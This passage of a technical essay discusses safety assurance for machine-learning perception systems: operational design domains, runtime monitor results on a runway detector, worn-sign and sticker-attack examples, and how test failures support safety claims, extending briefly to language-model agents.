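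Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, do not discuss this argument, but a distinction they draw provides a good reply. They separate the ODD, where the system is supposed to work, from the training distribution (inputs resembling the training data) and the model scope (inputs that a particular network gets right). The purpose of testing is to find inputs that are inside the ODD but outside the model scope. If developers replaced the ODD with a description of what the network can handle, they would have no standard for calling anything a failure.

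Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, say that nobody can specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, down to the level of pixels. They would use the ODD to decide where to collect data. Recordings from many real situations should then include details that nobody listed.

Dario and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives the objection more support than the reply. They trained a network to find runways in pictures taken during landing and tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures. One monitor rejected pictures taken from positions or angles outside the ODD, another rejected pictures whose brightness or other simple properties were unusual for the training data, and the last rejected pictures that produced unusual activity inside the network. These percentages follow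 from their results:

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Network wrong on rejected pictures | Network wrong on accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| Training distribution | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

Whether a picture met the operational design domain (ODD) was almost unrelated to whether the network got it right, although the ODD test was incomplete because the pictures had no weather information. Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have caught about 41%. The monitor that examined the network's own activity was the most selective, which fits Ryan and McDermid's proposal to study the network itself.

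In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the pictures. At the highest settings, artificial fog raised the error rate to 29% and random noise raised it to 82%. The two settings have no common scale, so the comparison is rough, but a pilot would probably have expected fog to cause more errors than noise.

### One failure outside the domain

For example, the sign reader's operational design domain includes fog with an optical range of at least 200 metres. In fog with a range of 80 metres, it misses a stop sign that a person can still read. A tester who kept only in-domain results would discard that image.

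Suppose the engineers investigate instead. When they restore the contrast of the sign's white border in the foggy picture, the detector finds the sign. When they fade the border in a photograph taken in clear weather, the detector misses it. The detector evidently relies on the border, and some real signs have worn borders. The engineers photograph 200 of these worn signs and 200 similar signs in good condition, all in clear weather. The detector misses 60 of the worn signs and 2 of the others.

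Ryan and McDermid's objection is right about the search, because deleting the foggy picture would have hidden a weakness that also exists inside the ODD. But neither the miss in thick fog nor the edited photographs show how often the system fails where it is supposed to work, so the reply is right about the claim. The evidence for a failure inside the ODD is the 60 misses on real signs in clear weather.

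Developers should therefore limit their safety claims to the ODD, but they should also search for weaknesses outside it. If one sign in 500 has a worn border, the weakness adds about 0.06 percentage points to the share of pictures in which the detector misses a sign. That is far below the 5% of frames that the York requirement allows, but the extra misses would occur at the same few signs every day.

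Part of the objection still holds. The engineers found the in-domain photographs only because they recognised the border as the cause. If the cause had been a texture that nobody could name, they would not have known what to photograph, and their failure to find an in-domain example would have been weak evidence that none existed. Ryan and McDermid expect it to be hard to translate a network's internal model into terms safety engineers can use. Retraining can also change what the network relies on, so the engineers would have to repeat the search after every update.

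Christensen and colleagues derive the ODD from recorded data, but this difficulty remains because a network can still fail in a recorded situation.

### Accidents and attacks

Frequency matters for accidental hazards. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a common one with mild consequences. But when two failures are equally severe, an engineer can reasonably give lower priority to one that occurs once in a billion signs than to one that occurs once in a thousand.

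This reasoning fails when somebody chooses the input. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) defines an adversary as someone who aims to cause harm by exploiting a system's autonomy or the technology behind it. Suppose a layout of stickers that arises by chance on one stop sign in a billion makes a detector miss the sign 80% of the time. Arising by chance, it adds less than one miss per billion signs. If an attacker puts the stickers on one sign that 5,000 cars with this detector pass each day, the detectors miss that sign about 4,000 times a day. The risk then depends on how likely anyone is to try the attack, how many vehicles pass the sign and how often the attack works.

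Realism still matters, but what counts as realistic depends on what the attacker can reach. If the manufacturer has good evidence that nobody can alter the data between the camera and the network, pixel noise is no better as a security test than as a test of ordinary driving.

A detector with a high average score can also be vulnerable to attack. In the York example, the stated conditions include signs with 10% of their face hidden, so they arguably include signs with stickers covering 10%. A detector could score 0.90 over thousands of pictures with leaves and dirt in random places and still fail whenever stickers cover the 10% that matters most.

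Attacks belong in the safety case even if they are rare on ordinary drives, though safety engineers sometimes treat them as a separate subject. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety work, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security work, which protects the system from its surroundings, but also counts a security threat as a possible hazard. Abrecht and colleagues use an adversarial patch as an example in their safety analysis, since a car that misses a stop sign may fail to stop, whatever caused it to miss the sign. The vehicle trials showed that a failed attack gives little reassurance.

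### From a failure to a claim

The following procedure draws these points together. It starts when an artificial input makes a system fail.

1. **Record the failure.** Keep the input, the version of the model, the method that produced the input and the number of attempts. One failure in 10 attempts and one in 100,000 look the same if only the failure survives. Run the unaltered version as a control.
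2. **Check validity.** Ask several people who don't know the expected answer what the picture shows. Automated validators can reduce the work but shouldn't have the last word. If there is no right answer, the remaining question is whether the system reports that it cannot see.
3. **Check realism.** Establish whether the system's own sensors could produce the input, if possible by building the scene and recording it. A picture that looks natural to a person has not passed this check.
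4. **Check the domain.** Compare measured conditions, such as optical range in metres, with the limits in the ODD. If the scene is outside, test whether the system recognised that and responded safely.
5. **Look for an in-domain counterpart.** Do this even if the input failed the realism or domain check. Change one property at a time until the answer changes, then record real scenes with and without that property. The draft ISO standard describes data sets of this kind, made of pairs that differ only in the property under study.
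6. **Decide what to claim.** Treat accidents and attacks separately, and state how the inputs were chosen.

The evidence supports different claims depending on how far the failure gets:

| What the engineers have | What they may claim | What they may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| A valid picture that no sensor could produce | The network changes its answer in response to this alteration | Any rate of failure in use |
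| A realistic failure outside the ODD | The system fails in that scene | That it fails where it is supposed to work |
| A realistic failure inside the ODD | The system can fail in a permitted scene | How often it will do so |
| Failures among inputs drawn in proportion to use | A failure rate, with a margin of error | Resistance to attack |
| A successful attack with real objects | An attacker can cause this error in the tested conditions | That the error is common on ordinary drives |

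The picture of the stop sign with invisible noise is valid but unrealistic, so the first row applies. If step 5 shows that the detector also misses real signs with worn borders, the engineers can make the claim in the third row, based on the new photographs. To estimate a failure rate, they still need to know how common worn borders are. If they find no real counterpart, they should keep the failure on file as unexplained, because a later version of the network or a different camera may reveal one.

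A pass must be interpreted with the same care. If the detector finds every sign in 200 photographs with worn borders, its true miss rate on similar photographs could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is weaker if the photographs show only 20 different signs. A pass in synthetic rain supports a claim about real rain only to the extent that someone has compared the two.

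### Domains for general-purpose AI

AMLAS is mainly for conventional machine learning, and its developers say that large language models are not their primary concern. Khlaaf proposes extending the ODD to these general-purpose systems. The extended ODD would describe the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could reach or leave the system, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design of aircraft and have no standard assessment for a "generic" one. A developer would likewise assess a language model separately for each intended use.

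*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, and includes permission in the ODD along with physical conditions. A hospital robot may be able to move through a crowded corridor but not be permitted to at certain hours. If it enters during those hours, it has left its ODD and the safety guarantees no longer hold.

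Ryan and McDermid's objection seems at least as serious for these systems. An ODD of "customer service, in English, for adults" defines which requests are in scope, but two requests that mean the same thing to a person can still get different answers. Language also has no obvious equivalent of optical range in metres, so a tester would find it harder to specify exactly where the domain ends.
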